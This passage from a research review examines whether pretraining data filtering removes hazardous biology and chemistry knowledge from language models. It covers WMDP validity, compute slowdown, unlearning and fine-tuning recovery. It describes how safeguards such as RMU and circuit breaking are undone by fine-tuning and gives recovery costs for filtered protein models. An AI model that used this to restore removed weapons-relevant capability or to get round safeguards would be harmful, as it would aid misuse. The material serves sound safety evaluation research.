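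Questions with several correct statements are easier to adapt. The developer could score each statement separately by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to "true" and "false" after it. But the human scores suggest that the questions are hard even for specialists. A 7-billion-parameter model would probably score little better than chance with or without filtered training data, so the corrected WMDP sets remain the more practical choice at that size.

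## Whether the capability went or only the text that resembles the test

The corrected question sets give a better measure of whether a model knows what WMDP asks. But a developer filters a corpus to remove a whole body of dangerous knowledge, and the questions cover only part of it. To get from the score to a claim about the whole, the developer has to argue roughly as follows:

1. The filtered model scores lower on the hazard benchmark than a matched unfiltered model.
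2. The benchmark's questions are a fair sample of the hazardous knowledge.
3. The filter removed tested and untested knowledge at about the same rate.
4. Therefore, the filtered model has lost about as much hazardous knowledge as its score suggests.

Comparing matched pairs of models shows that filtering lowers the test score, although the size of the fall is uncertain because models can get some questions right from the answer choices alone. WMDP found similar accuracy on public and withheld questions, which gives some support to reading a lower score as a lost capability. That support is weaker for the kind of help that worries developers most, because a multiple-choice question tests a single fact. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, explains that they are not mainly meant to stop people extracting single, commonly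 available facts. The experts Anthropic consulted thought repeated help over a long process was the greater danger.

The third premise, equal removal, has had the least attention, perhaps because it looks like the second. Suppose a school inspector picks ten classrooms at random, and the head teacher learns which ten and has only those cleaned. The sample is still random, but it no longer shows how clean the school is. In the same way, a fair set of questions can mislead if the filter was built from the material behind them. Such a filter can lower the score by removing test-like text, just as a quality filter can raise it by favouring that text.

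### A hundred facts and twenty questions

Suppose 100 facts matter to someone who wants to pick locks, and a test covers 20 of them. A model trained on unfiltered data knows all 100. The developer builds a filter from the same locksmithing course that the test's writers used, so the filter catches most documents that use the course's vocabulary and a smaller share of the rest.

| | Facts | Share removed | Facts removed |
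|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Untested | 80 | 40% | 32 |
| All | 100 | 50% | 50 |

Leaving guessing aside, the filtered model answers 2 of the 20 questions, so the test suggests that the filter removed 90% of the knowledge. The true figure is 50%. In general, if q is the share of facts that the test covers,

true removal = q × (removal of tested facts) + (1 − q) × (removal of untested facts)

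and the test overstates removal by (1 − q) times the difference between the two rates, here 0.8 × 50, or 40 percentage points. Real subjects contain far more facts than any test can cover. If the same 20 questions stood for 1,000 facts, true removal would be 41%, almost the same as the rate for untested facts.

The test can also understate removal. With the two rates swapped, it would indicate 40% removal when the filter had removed 80%. This could happen with WMDP because its questions deliberately cover harmless precursor knowledge. Many papers and textbooks may repeat that knowledge, while the most dangerous details may appear in only a few documents, and a filter might catch all of them.

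Even the true share of facts removed is an imperfect measure of how much capability the model lost. Anthropic describes weapons development as usually having one or more bottleneck steps. Removing the one fact needed at a bottleneck may leave the model of little use to an attacker who cannot find that fact elsewhere, even if the model keeps every other fact. Removing half of the other facts but leaving that one may matter much less.

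### How filters and tests came to share sources

*Deep Ignorance* used the same collection of papers to build its filter and to test it. EleutherAI took its blocklist terms from WMDP's forget corpus, a set of 24,453 documents that accompanies the benchmark, and used WMDP-Bio as its main hazard test. It also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, but from abstracts in the forget corpus. When it later tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, it trained the models on the same corpus. The filtered models relearned slowly, which is partial evidence that the knowledge was gone, but only for the topics in those papers.

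A shared source matters because a small difference in recall can become a large difference in knowledge. Suppose a model learns a fact if even one document stating it remains, and the filter catches each such document independently with probability c. The filter then removes a fact stated in n documents with probability cⁿ. With five documents per fact, a filter with 98% recall on the tested topics and 83% on untested topics removes 90% of the tested facts but only 39% of the untested ones. This 15-point gap in recall almost exactly reproduces the lock-picking example. Models often need to see a fact more than once, so the real effect is probably smaller. The 98% matches EleutherAI's figure for its blocklist, whose recall on other hazardous biology is unknown.

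The breadth of the blocklist is a good reason to think that removal was not so uneven. It includes terms as general as "pathogen", and it removed 8% to 9% of all documents, many of them harmless, such as news about oil prices during the pandemic. This over-filtering looks like a fault on a retain test, but it means the filter probably also removed a lot of hazardous virology that WMDP doesn't cover.

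That argument is weaker for narrower filters. EleutherAI's extra-weak filter lowered the WMDP score a good deal while removing few documents. Those documents may have held most of the dangerous knowledge, or they may have been the text most like WMDP's source papers, with hazardous knowledge surviving elsewhere in the corpus. The WMDP scores would be the same in either case, so a developer who prefers the narrow filter because it does less damage would need another test to tell which happened.

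Chen and colleagues' filter and test were less closely linked. The harmful synthetic documents on which they compared classifiers came from WMDP questions, and so did the test they used to choose a filter and highlight a threshold. Likewise, the harmless documents and the main retain test both came from MMLU's chemistry and biology questions.

In that study, though, fitting the filter to the test's material did not guarantee a lower score. Adding the classifier that best recognised answers to WMDP questions made the filter worse. The chosen filter also removed only a third of the above-chance score, so it was hardly an extreme fit to the test. Chen and colleagues could have guarded against selection by choosing the filter on half of the questions and reporting the score on the other half, but both halves would still have covered the same topics.

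### Tests that would separate the two readings

The most direct check is a benchmark that the filter's builders never saw. In the lock-picking example, the filtered model would answer about 12 questions correctly on a second test of 20 untested facts, compared with 2 on the first test. If the filter had removed tested and untested facts equally, the two scores would be about the same. EleutherAI's 1,000 questions can't provide this check because they come from the same source as the blocklist. The 122 questions withheld from WMDP would be a start, although they came from the same writing process as the released ones.

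Finding an unseen benchmark of the right difficulty is hard, because a filter's effect would be hard to see if models score near chance or near the top. Small proxy models score near chance on the newer virology tests. Ho and Berg note in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the leading models already score near the top on most public multiple-choice tests in this field.

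A developer can also leave one hazardous topic out when building the filter. WMDP-Bio has six topics, among them dual-use virology, viral vector research and reverse genetics. The developer could build a blocklist from papers on five topics, train a model on the filtered corpus, and test it on the sixth. If the score on the sixth topic fell nearly as much as the scores on the other five, the filter would probably generalise to hazardous biology that nobody had thought to test. The same unfiltered model could serve as the baseline for every topic, so each held-out topic would need only one more training run. Neither EleutherAI nor Chen and colleagues report such an experiment. The held-out topic must be one the filter is meant to remove, since a virology filter doesn't need to remove knowledge of nuclear physics.

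Measuring loss on independently collected text avoids the need to write questions. Experts who have not seen the filter could gather hazardous papers, manuals and forum posts, and the developer could compare how well the filtered and unfiltered models predict them. The loss depends on every fact in the text, including ones that would make poor exam questions. It also depends on vocabulary and style, so it could rise because the jargon was missing from a model's training data, even if the model could work out the content.

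Rathi and Radford used loss in this way for medicine. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes work with the research company AE Studio, also reports next-token prediction results, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. The researchers compared ordinary filtering with GRAM, a method that confines each kind of knowledge to a set of neurons that a developer can delete after training. Deleting a set worked about as well as never training on that category of text. These experiments remove text by known category, so they show what happens when a developer can label the unwanted text well, and are less informative about hazardous documents that a filter fails to recognise. Anthropic also notes that it did not test performance on real tasks.

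Free-response questions would show whether a model can produce a fact without seeing it among the options. Cloze scoring tests this only partly, because the options still limit the answer. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a grading method that developers could adapt. To measure how much people could extract from a guarded model, Anthropic asked eight questions about chemical weapons and graded each answer by how many specific details it contained. It compiled the list of details from points that recurred in the answers of a model trained without safeguards. On the first question, answers obtained by getting round the safeguards averaged 4.2 points, compared with 6.8 for the unguarded model. Applied to a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one, the method could reveal a partial loss that a right-or-wrong question would miss. However,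 a list drawn from one model's answers rewards agreement with that model, even where it is wrong.

Expert tasks come closest to measuring the capability itself. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that a quiz is not enough and that developers should measure how much a model helps people compared with the internet alone. Such trials are expensive and noisy. In a 2024 laboratory trial, Anthropic had eight people carry out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement. Using such trials to test a data filter would require a filtered model good enough to be useful and an unfiltered twin to compare with it. So far, Anthropic has described these trials only for its Claude models, without such a twin.

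### Wei's statement and O'Brien's reply

The most relevant report from inside a leading company is short and has no numbers. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, wrote on X in early 2026 that the company had looked into filtering training data related to chemical and biological weapons and decided it was not the right fit. Removing only very specific information, such as text directly about these weapons, had relatively small effects on the models' capabilities in those fields. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful for science.

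Wei accepted that filtering is attractive because a model that knows little about weapons is of little use to an attacker, even after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round its safeguards) or the theft of its weights. The tradeoff might also be different for topics with few legitimate uses. For weapons, Wei preferred classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs, partly because Anthropic can update them quickly and partly because models can increasingly look up what they don't know.

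Unequal removal would explain the weak effect of narrow filtering. A filter aimed at text about weapons removes the documents most obviously about the hazard, but much of the useful knowledge stays in ordinary papers. However, the result would be the same if the filter missed too many documents, or if the model could infer the missing facts from general science. Some evidence weighs against inference as the main explanation, at least for smaller models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. In the GRAM experiments, the gap between models with and without a category of knowledge also widened with size, up to 5 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger and reason much better, so the trend may not hold for them.

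Wei's account may also conflict less with Chen and colleagues' study than it seems to. Their 33% reduction was a fall of 2.9 percentage points on a multiple-choice test, which researchers could reasonably call either a substantial cut in measured knowledge or a small effect on capability. The two accounts would conflict only if they used similar tests, and Wei did not name any.

O'Brien, of the *Deep Ignorance* team, replied in a personal capacity that such accounts were useful but that the field needed more evidence before changing its view of filtering. O'Brien asked:

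- how the loss of dangerous capability compared with the loss of neighbouring legitimate knowledge,
- whether the filter was a simple blocklist or had several stages,
- whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, or fine-tuned on safe text to restore lost knowledge,
- whether the tests were textbook-like or practical tasks written by experts, and
- whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

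The question about tests matters most for equal removal. If Anthropic saw scores fall a lot on WMDP but only a little on expert tasks, Wei's statement would be strong evidence that a filter can remove what a benchmark measures and leave most of the capability. If scores fell only a little on both, the filter was probably just weak. The replacement documents matter too, because *Deep Ignorance* found that they preserved much of the harmless biology that Wei expected broad filtering to destroy.

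O'Brien agreed that it would be hard to make precise cuts with simple filters, but suggested a way to avoid much of the harm that broad filtering would do to science. A developer could train a model for the general public on filtered data, then give registered scientists a copy trained further on the removed text. This would not show whether the public model had lost the capability.

Wei had access to experiments that no outsider can run, so the statement deserves some weight. But it summarizes unpublished work, and Wei was an employee of a company that had chosen another safeguard. The statement is a reason to doubt that results on small models and quizzes carry over to frontier models, though without the scores, readers can't tell which step in the argument fails.

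### What the released Claude models show

One participant in the debate over Wei's statement said that Anthropic had filtered weapons-related text for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and still could not show that the model was below its danger threshold. Anthropic's documents clearly support the claim about the threshold but leave the filtering uncertain. The account of training data in the model's *System Card* (2025) mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification, but does not specify what the classifiers looked for or how much they removed. EleutherAI lists the card among developers' public mentions of filtering for harmful content, so a weapons filter is possible.

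The tests gave a mixed picture:

| Test | Claude Opus 4's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | 63% average score | 25% with the internet alone |
| Two long virology tasks | 0.83 and 0.72 | Below 0.50 would have indicated low risk |
| Questions on biological weapons | Beat experts on 17 of 33 | 18 of 33 for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | At or above human level on three | Human scientists |

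In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Everyone made at least one critical error, with or without Claude. Biosecurity specialists who questioned the model found it more accurate than before in some areas but still poor in other key parts. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training, and released it with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

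Opus 4 improved at long tasks while its score on specialised weapons questions stayed flat. A filter that removed specific facts and left general skill intact could produce that pattern, but so could several other things. Anthropic also considers the weapons questions unreliable because human graders score them inconsistently. Nobody outside the company can tell these explanations apart without an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

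The tests would also be poor at detecting a filter's effect on the model's stored knowledge. Anthropic gives the model search and research tools for knowledge tests, so it may be able to look up facts that a filter removed. The planning trial has too few participants to detect anything but a very large effect. Anthropic reports each group's average with an uncertainty of ±13 points. If these are standard errors, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 18 points, so a filter would have to remove nearly all of Claude's 38-point advantage over the internet for the trial to detect it.

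Anthropic did not rely on data filtering as a safeguard for Opus 4, whatever filtering the model had. Its list of measures for meeting the stricter standard includes classifiers on inputs and outputs, monitoring, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and controlled access for trusted users, but not filtered training data. This is consistent with Wei's later account.

Anthropic's public entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5, from September 2026, again describes data cleaning and filtering only in general terms. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Anthropic treats several of its models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds. Any filtering of those models' training data therefore did not rule out that level of help, but it may still have removed a good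 deal of knowledge. Chen and colleagues' study does include a matching unfiltered model for comparison, but that model scored only 33.7% on WMDP, so it probably knows too little for the expert tasks that Anthropic gives its released models.

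## Measuring removal by compute instead of test scores

Measuring loss avoids the floor effect, because even a model that knows too little to answer WMDP questions can predict a virology paper better or worse than another model. But a difference in loss is hard to interpret. A gap of 0.1 may take little extra training to close in a small model and much more in a large one. Gaps on different domains, such as medical articles and computer code, are also not comparable. Compute slowdown converts the gap into the factor by which the filter increases the training compute needed to reach a given loss on a domain.

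### From a loss to a slowdown

The developer trains unfiltered models with several compute budgets C and plots their loss on the forget domain against compute, with both axes logarithmic. The points often lie close to a straight line, which means that the loss follows a power law:

unfiltered loss = a × C^(−α)

The developer then trains a filtered model, measures its loss on the same text, and finds the budget at which the unfiltered curve reaches that loss:

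slowdown = compute of the filtered model / compute of an unfiltered model with the same loss

Suppose the unfiltered loss is 4 × C^(−0.1), with C in units of 10¹⁸ operations, and the filtered loss is 4.4 × C^(−0.04). A filtered model trained with 1,000 units has a loss of 3.34. An unfiltered model reaches that loss when C = (4 / 3.34)¹⁰, or about 6.1 units, so the slowdown is 1,000 / 6.1, or about 164. The same calculation for smaller budgets gives:

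| Compute | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Unfiltered compute for the filtered loss | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.40 | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.18 | 4.01 | 0.97 | 10 |
| 100 | 2.52 | 3.66 | 2.4 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 3.34 | 6.1 | 164 |

The slowdown grows with compute because the filtered curve is flatter. If the filtered curve's exponent is β, the slowdown is proportional to C^(1 − β/α), so ten times the compute roughly quadruples it here. Small exponents also magnify errors. With α at 0.1, a 1% error in the filtered loss changes the slowdown by about 10%. If the smallest unfiltered model used one unit of compute, the developer could fill in the top two rows only by extrapolating the curve.

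### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Rathi and Radford used this measure to study filtering on a harmless subject. Their forget domain was medicine, which included clinical practice, drugs, human physiology, virology and immunology but excluded psychiatry and public health. The nearest retain domain was biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter from FineWeb-Edu, and measured loss on medical papers from PubMed, biology papers from bioRxiv, and papers on other subjects.

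One experiment compared removing whole documents with two ways of filtering single tokens. With masking, the model still reads a medical token as context but isn't trained to predict it. Token removal also replaces it with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

Medical text is spread across most documents, and only about 23% contain no medical tokens. The document classifier flags 18% of documents, and about half the tokens in those are not medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical passages in the documents it keeps.

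Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling documents. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features with roughly identifiable meanings. They chose 600 medical features in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, and labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activations, to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". Labelling the entire corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so they used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a classifier on top of a 224-million-parameter model. That model reads text in both directions, since only context shows whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program.

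### A slowdown of 7,000

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown on medical text was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The formula in the paper's appendix gives the inverse of these figures.

These factors are easier to picture as model sizes. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so the size of the equivalent unfiltered model is the filtered model's size divided by the square root of the slowdown. By this estimate, the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-removal model about as well as one with 22 million.

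Twenty-two million parameters is well below the 61 million of the smallest model in the main series, so Rathi and Radford must have extended the unfiltered curve or included a 13-million-parameter model from their list of settings. The exact factor is uncertain, but the result implies that the largest token-removal model did worse on medical text than an unfiltered model with about 1/890 of its compute.

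The test also favours token filtering. The researchers used their autoencoder method to strip unrelated tokens from the test articles, so they measured loss on the kind of token their classifier was trained to find. They acknowledge that measuring loss gives masking an advantage, because masking acts directly on the loss for those tokens. A model trained with removal is further handicapped because medical terms almost never appeared in its training data, even as context.

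For a fairer comparison, they fine-tuned the largest models on general multiple-choice questions and gave them medical exams. The filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian entrance exams and the US licensing exam. Token filtering lowered the US exam score and the medical MMLU score further than document filtering did. It slightly reduced biology scores and had no effect on other subjects. The exam results confirm that token filtering removes more than document filtering, but they can't show how much more because scores near chance have little room to fall.

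Free-response questions showed a larger difference. Rathi and Radford trained the models to chat, asked them health questions that people often search for, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge the answers. Token filtering made correct answers about 10 times rarer than in the unfiltered model according to the paper's text, and up to 20 times rarer according to a figure caption. Relevant and coherent answers became three to four times rarer. Document filtering had a smaller effect, and none of the filters made responses to ordinary requests much worse. One question was how adults get botulism. The unfiltered model's answer included the right bacterium. The document-filtered model's answer gave contaminated food as the cause but listed the wrong microbes, and the masked model's answer gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

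An answer counted as coherent if it was fluent English, so these models had not only lost facts but often could not write normally about medicine. They were no harder to control, however. After training to refuse health questions, the token-removal model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily learn to refuse when a prompt contains unfamiliar words, whereas recognising toxic text requires detecting familiar words in a bad context.

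### High loss without removal

Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method introduced with WMDP. RMU takes a finished model and pushes its internal representations of forget-domain text towards a random vector, while trying to preserve its representations of other text. The researchers fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss matched the unfiltered model's. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing masking took 3 times as many and undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

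Before fine-tuning, the RMU model had a loss of 10.73 on the test text, three times that of the token-removal model. By loss alone, RMU would have looked like by far the most thorough method, but its loss fell steeply within a few steps of fine-tuning. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Beyond Data Filtering* that RMU took a seventh as many steps to undo as their own method, which acts during pretraining. High loss can mean that a model never learned something or that a later intervention is hiding what it learned. Compute slowdown is therefore fair for comparing filters with each other, but not for comparing them with unlearning.

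Token removal's 7,000-fold slowdown was more than 200 times that of document filtering, but undoing it by fine-tuning took only about nine times as many tokens. The two measures can differ because the slowdown concerns training from scratch, while fine-tuning starts from a model that already knows the language and the neighbouring science. A developer worried about fine-tuning should therefore expect a much smaller advantage from token removal than the slowdowns suggest.

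### Imperfect labels

To see how much classifier errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters. If the classifier is right with probability p and the researchers flip a share r of its labels, the new error rate is

1 − p(1 − r) − r(1 − p)

The classifier agreed with the autoencoder's labels 89% of the time, so flipping 5% of labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Even small increases in the error rate made the slowdown much smaller, while further increases had less additional effect.

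Random flips only roughly model real mistakes because they leave isolated words. A classifier that misses every page written in a certain jargon leaves whole explanations intact.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold so that it removes more text. Rathi and Radford found that, with enough compute, this brought models closer to the ideal of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere, though it also made them somewhat worse at everything. Filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about a tenth as effective as filtering from the start.

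### A wider gap but a more knowledgeable model

Rathi and Radford's trend also holds for rarer subjects and larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes in full GRAM, the method that confines knowledge to removable neurons. For comparison, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained ordinary filtered models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each made up about 0.25% of the unfiltered data. The filtered models were trained on virology but not on the other three subjects, so the trend does not directly cover removing virology.

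Their compute ratio is the fraction of its training that an unfiltered model of the same size had completed when it reached the filtered model's loss. On the excluded subjects, the ratio fell as models grew, while on general text and virology it stayed close to 1. The inverse of the ratio is a kind of slowdown, but it is not comparable with the 7,000. A large model early in training usually needs more compute to reach a modest loss than a small model trained to completion, so this method gives smaller factors. The trend is based on three runs per size up to 800 million parameters and single runs at 2 and 5 billion. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports a matching trend from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

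Roland and colleagues suggest an explanation. A small model improves on nuclear physics papers mostly by learning how English and scientific prose work, which it can also learn from other text. A larger model has already learned this, so more of its further improvement comes from learning nuclear physics itself, which a model trained on the filtered corpus never sees.

Roland and colleagues point out in their summary that bigger filtered models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, even as the gap widens. Rathi and Radford's filtered models also kept improving on medical text as they grew, though more slowly. Loss on the forget domain would rise with size only if the slowdown grew faster than compute.

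This matters to a developer who wants to keep a model below a fixed level of danger. In the invented example, suppose unfiltered models become dangerous at 5 units of compute. The filtered model trained with 100 units is safe because it is equivalent to an unfiltered model trained with 2.4. The one trained with 1,000 units is equivalent to an unfiltered model trained with 6.1, so it is dangerous even though its slowdown is four times as large. The developer should therefore compare the filtered target model with the smallest dangerous unfiltered model, as well as with an unfiltered model of its own size.

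Even a 7,000-fold slowdown may not be enough to keep the largest current models from learning a filtered subject. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs take about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. With that slowdown, a filtered model trained at this scale would be equivalent to an unfiltered one trained with about 7 × 10²² operations. That is three times the compute used to train the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model, which did far better than chance on WMDP-Bio. If the slowdown keeps growing with scale, it may be much larger for these runs. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could also reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

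### How closely medicine resembles weapons knowledge

Medical knowledge is in several ways a reasonable stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. Both involve technical vocabulary, appear in papers and textbooks, and depend on ordinary biology that the developer wants to keep. Medicine also has established exams on which an unfiltered model of 1.8 billion parameters can beat chance.

Medical text is much more common than text about biological threats. The document classifier flagged 18% of FineWeb-Edu, while the first stage of EleutherAI's biothreat filter flagged about a tenth of documents, most of them probably harmless. An unfiltered model learns less about a rare subject, so even a perfect filter has less to remove. Roland and colleagues' results are reassuring because the gap widened even for subjects that made up 0.25% of the data. However, a real hazard filter would lack their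 accurate labels.

Labels may also be harder to get for weapons. Rathi and Radford note that autoencoders for small models may lack suitable features in more difficult fields. This seems manageable, because token classifiers they trained on labels for whole sentences or documents filtered only slightly worse.

A more serious difference is where the filter has to draw the boundary. Rathi and Radford's forget domain includes all of virology and immunology, so their filter only has to separate one broad subject from another. A weapons filter has to divide virology, where hazardous and legitimate work share terms and methods. Rathi and Radford's biology results therefore probably understate how much an equally thorough weapons filter would harm a model's knowledge of the closest legitimate research.

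Average loss also summarises medical knowledge better than weapons knowledge, where a single bottleneck step may matter most. When Roland and colleagues deleted a GRAM module, loss rose mainly on a small set of specialised tokens, and averaging over whole papers dilutes that increase. A harder stand-in, closer to the real problem, would remove a single procedure within one medical specialty, keep the rest of that specialty, and measure loss only on the tokens that state the crucial steps.

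## Whether fine-tuning brings the capability back

Compute slowdown measures how much a filter hinders training from scratch. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can skip that training and fine-tune the model on the missing subject. Recovery cost measures how much fine-tuning data or compute a filtered model needs to match the unfiltered model on the forget domain.

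### Hidden and absent knowledge

A model can do badly on a subject it has learned, as results with the unlearning method RMU showed. To explain this, EleutherAI quotes a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, who argue that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" and leaves the underlying capabilities unchanged. A little more fine-tuning can then revive them.

Fine-tuning can reveal a difference between models that have the same initial score. Suppose two models both score 25% on a four-option lock-picking test. After brief fine-tuning on cookery recipes, the first scores 60%. Recipes contain nothing about locks, so the answers must already have been in its parameters. The second still scores 25% after the recipes and reaches 60% only after long training on lock-picking manuals, which suggests that it had to learn the answers.

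When researchers measure the resources needed to recover a capability by fine-tuning, they get an upper bound on the true minimum. They try a few methods and report the one that needed the least, but another might need less. If all of these methods fail, another might still work. The bound also covers only the resources they count, usually computation. An attacker who has to find or write the training text may need much more time or money.

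### Fine-tuning the Deep Ignorance models

EleutherAI fine-tuned its models on the papers in WMDP's forget corpus. Each run went through the corpus twice, for a total of about 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. Of the four runs per model, two adjusted all the parameters and two trained only a small set of added ones.

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning far longer than models with safeguards that EleutherAI had added after pretraining. Researchers had consistently undone earlier safeguards of that kind within several hundred steps, and EleutherAI estimates the improvement at more than tenfold. Filtering also did better in every other tampering test except an attack on the models' internal activity during multiple-choice questions. That attack failed under cloze scoring, so EleutherAI suspects that it taught the models general tricks for choosing between options.

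In the most informative test, EleutherAI fine-tuned the models on unrelated text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The circuit-breaking safeguard quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' hazard scores did not change. General encyclopedia articles could hardly have taught the circuit-broken models the answers, so those models must still have known them. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore remove such a safeguard by accident.

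Fine-tuning on text that matches the benchmark less closely than the forget corpus does would probably have restored the capability more slowly. But EleutherAI expects that other attacks could recover more of the capability from its models than the ones it tried.

### Whether suitable data is the bottleneck

EleutherAI concedes that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands. Its case for filtering therefore depends on the difficulty of obtaining the training data. EleutherAI estimates, based on the $200,000 spent on WMDP, that good fine-tuning text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require substantial expert help. Text with truly dangerous details might be even harder to assemble. EleutherAI did not release the documents its filter had removed because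 they would have made a convenient training set.

This argument is plausible but untested. The $200,000 paid for exam questions as well as text, and much of the text is existing scientific papers. EleutherAI acknowledges that nobody knows how the effort spent on a dataset relates to its effectiveness. The argument is strongest for knowledge that is scattered or unpublished, and weakest where public databases already hold the missing data in a convenient form.

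### Removing viruses from protein models

Protein sequences are an example of such public data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* measures both what a filter removes and how much effort it takes to restore it. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions published the paper in October 2026. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. ESM-2, the type of model in the study, learns by predicting hidden letters from the rest of the string.

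The researchers trained models of 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens from a database of nearly 50 million sequences. They compared an unfiltered corpus with four filtered ones. Each filter in this list also removes everything that the filters above it do:

| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
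| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viral proteins and similar non-viral ones | 2,363,337 | 4.8% |

At 3 billion parameters, they trained models only on the unfiltered corpus and with the two broadest filters.

Filtering raised the loss on viral proteins at every model size, while the loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008. The researchers also tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations by comparing their rankings with laboratory measurements. Removing all viral proteins clearly lowered the Spearman correlation on viral proteins in only the two largest models, by 0.068 and 0.124. In a third test, the models predicted which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. Their precision on viral proteins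 fell by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and 2.8 at 3 billion.

The damage grew with model size because the filtered models gained less from scaling. From the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, the correlation for mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196. For models trained without viral data, it rose by 0.071, or 36% as much (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 for both sets of models.

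Retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the increase in loss in the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins, and they were the only family for which mutation predictions clearly got worse. The unfiltered models also predicted retroviruses best, so those predictions had more room to get worse. Because of this form of floor effect, average performance can fall a lot while performance on other viruses barely changes.

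Broader filters raised viral loss more, but with sharply diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised it by 0.102 and the broadest by 0.161, although the broadest removed 42 times as many sequences. Narrow filters mainly affected the families they removed, so a developer can't count on removing a few dangerous families to weaken a model's performance on related ones.

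### What recovery cost

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences for 1.3 billion tokens, testing them along the way. They counted a model as recovered at the first test in which it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. Models of every size recovered within that budget, on both loss and average mutation prediction. For models trained with the broadest filter, recovery took this much compute, in units of 10¹⁸ operations:

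| Parameters | Loss on viral proteins | Predicting mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The largest figure corresponds to 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Fine-tuning slightly worsened the models' predictions for non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, their loss on these proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026, far less than the gap on viral proteins that fine-tuning closed.

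A model could match the unfiltered one on these tests and still be worse for practical use. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter models on laboratory measurements. Afterward, the recovered model's correlation on held-out viral tests was within 0.001 of the unfiltered model's, while the correlation of the filtered model that had not recovered was 0.063 below the unfiltered model's.

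Training only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins recovered some of the lost performance, raising the filtered model's correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between them narrowed only from about 0.12 to 0.09. The filtered model therefore had some unused ability that carried over from other proteins, but most of the gap seems to reflect knowledge it never acquired.

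The researchers trained each model only once and stopped at 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The filter's effect was still growing when they stopped, so longer training might also have raised the recovery cost. Their dollar figures leave out the cost of finding data, which is reasonable for proteins because most protein data is public. They also measured how well the models predict viral proteins rather than how much harm someone could do with the models.

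### Much more resistant, and still cheap

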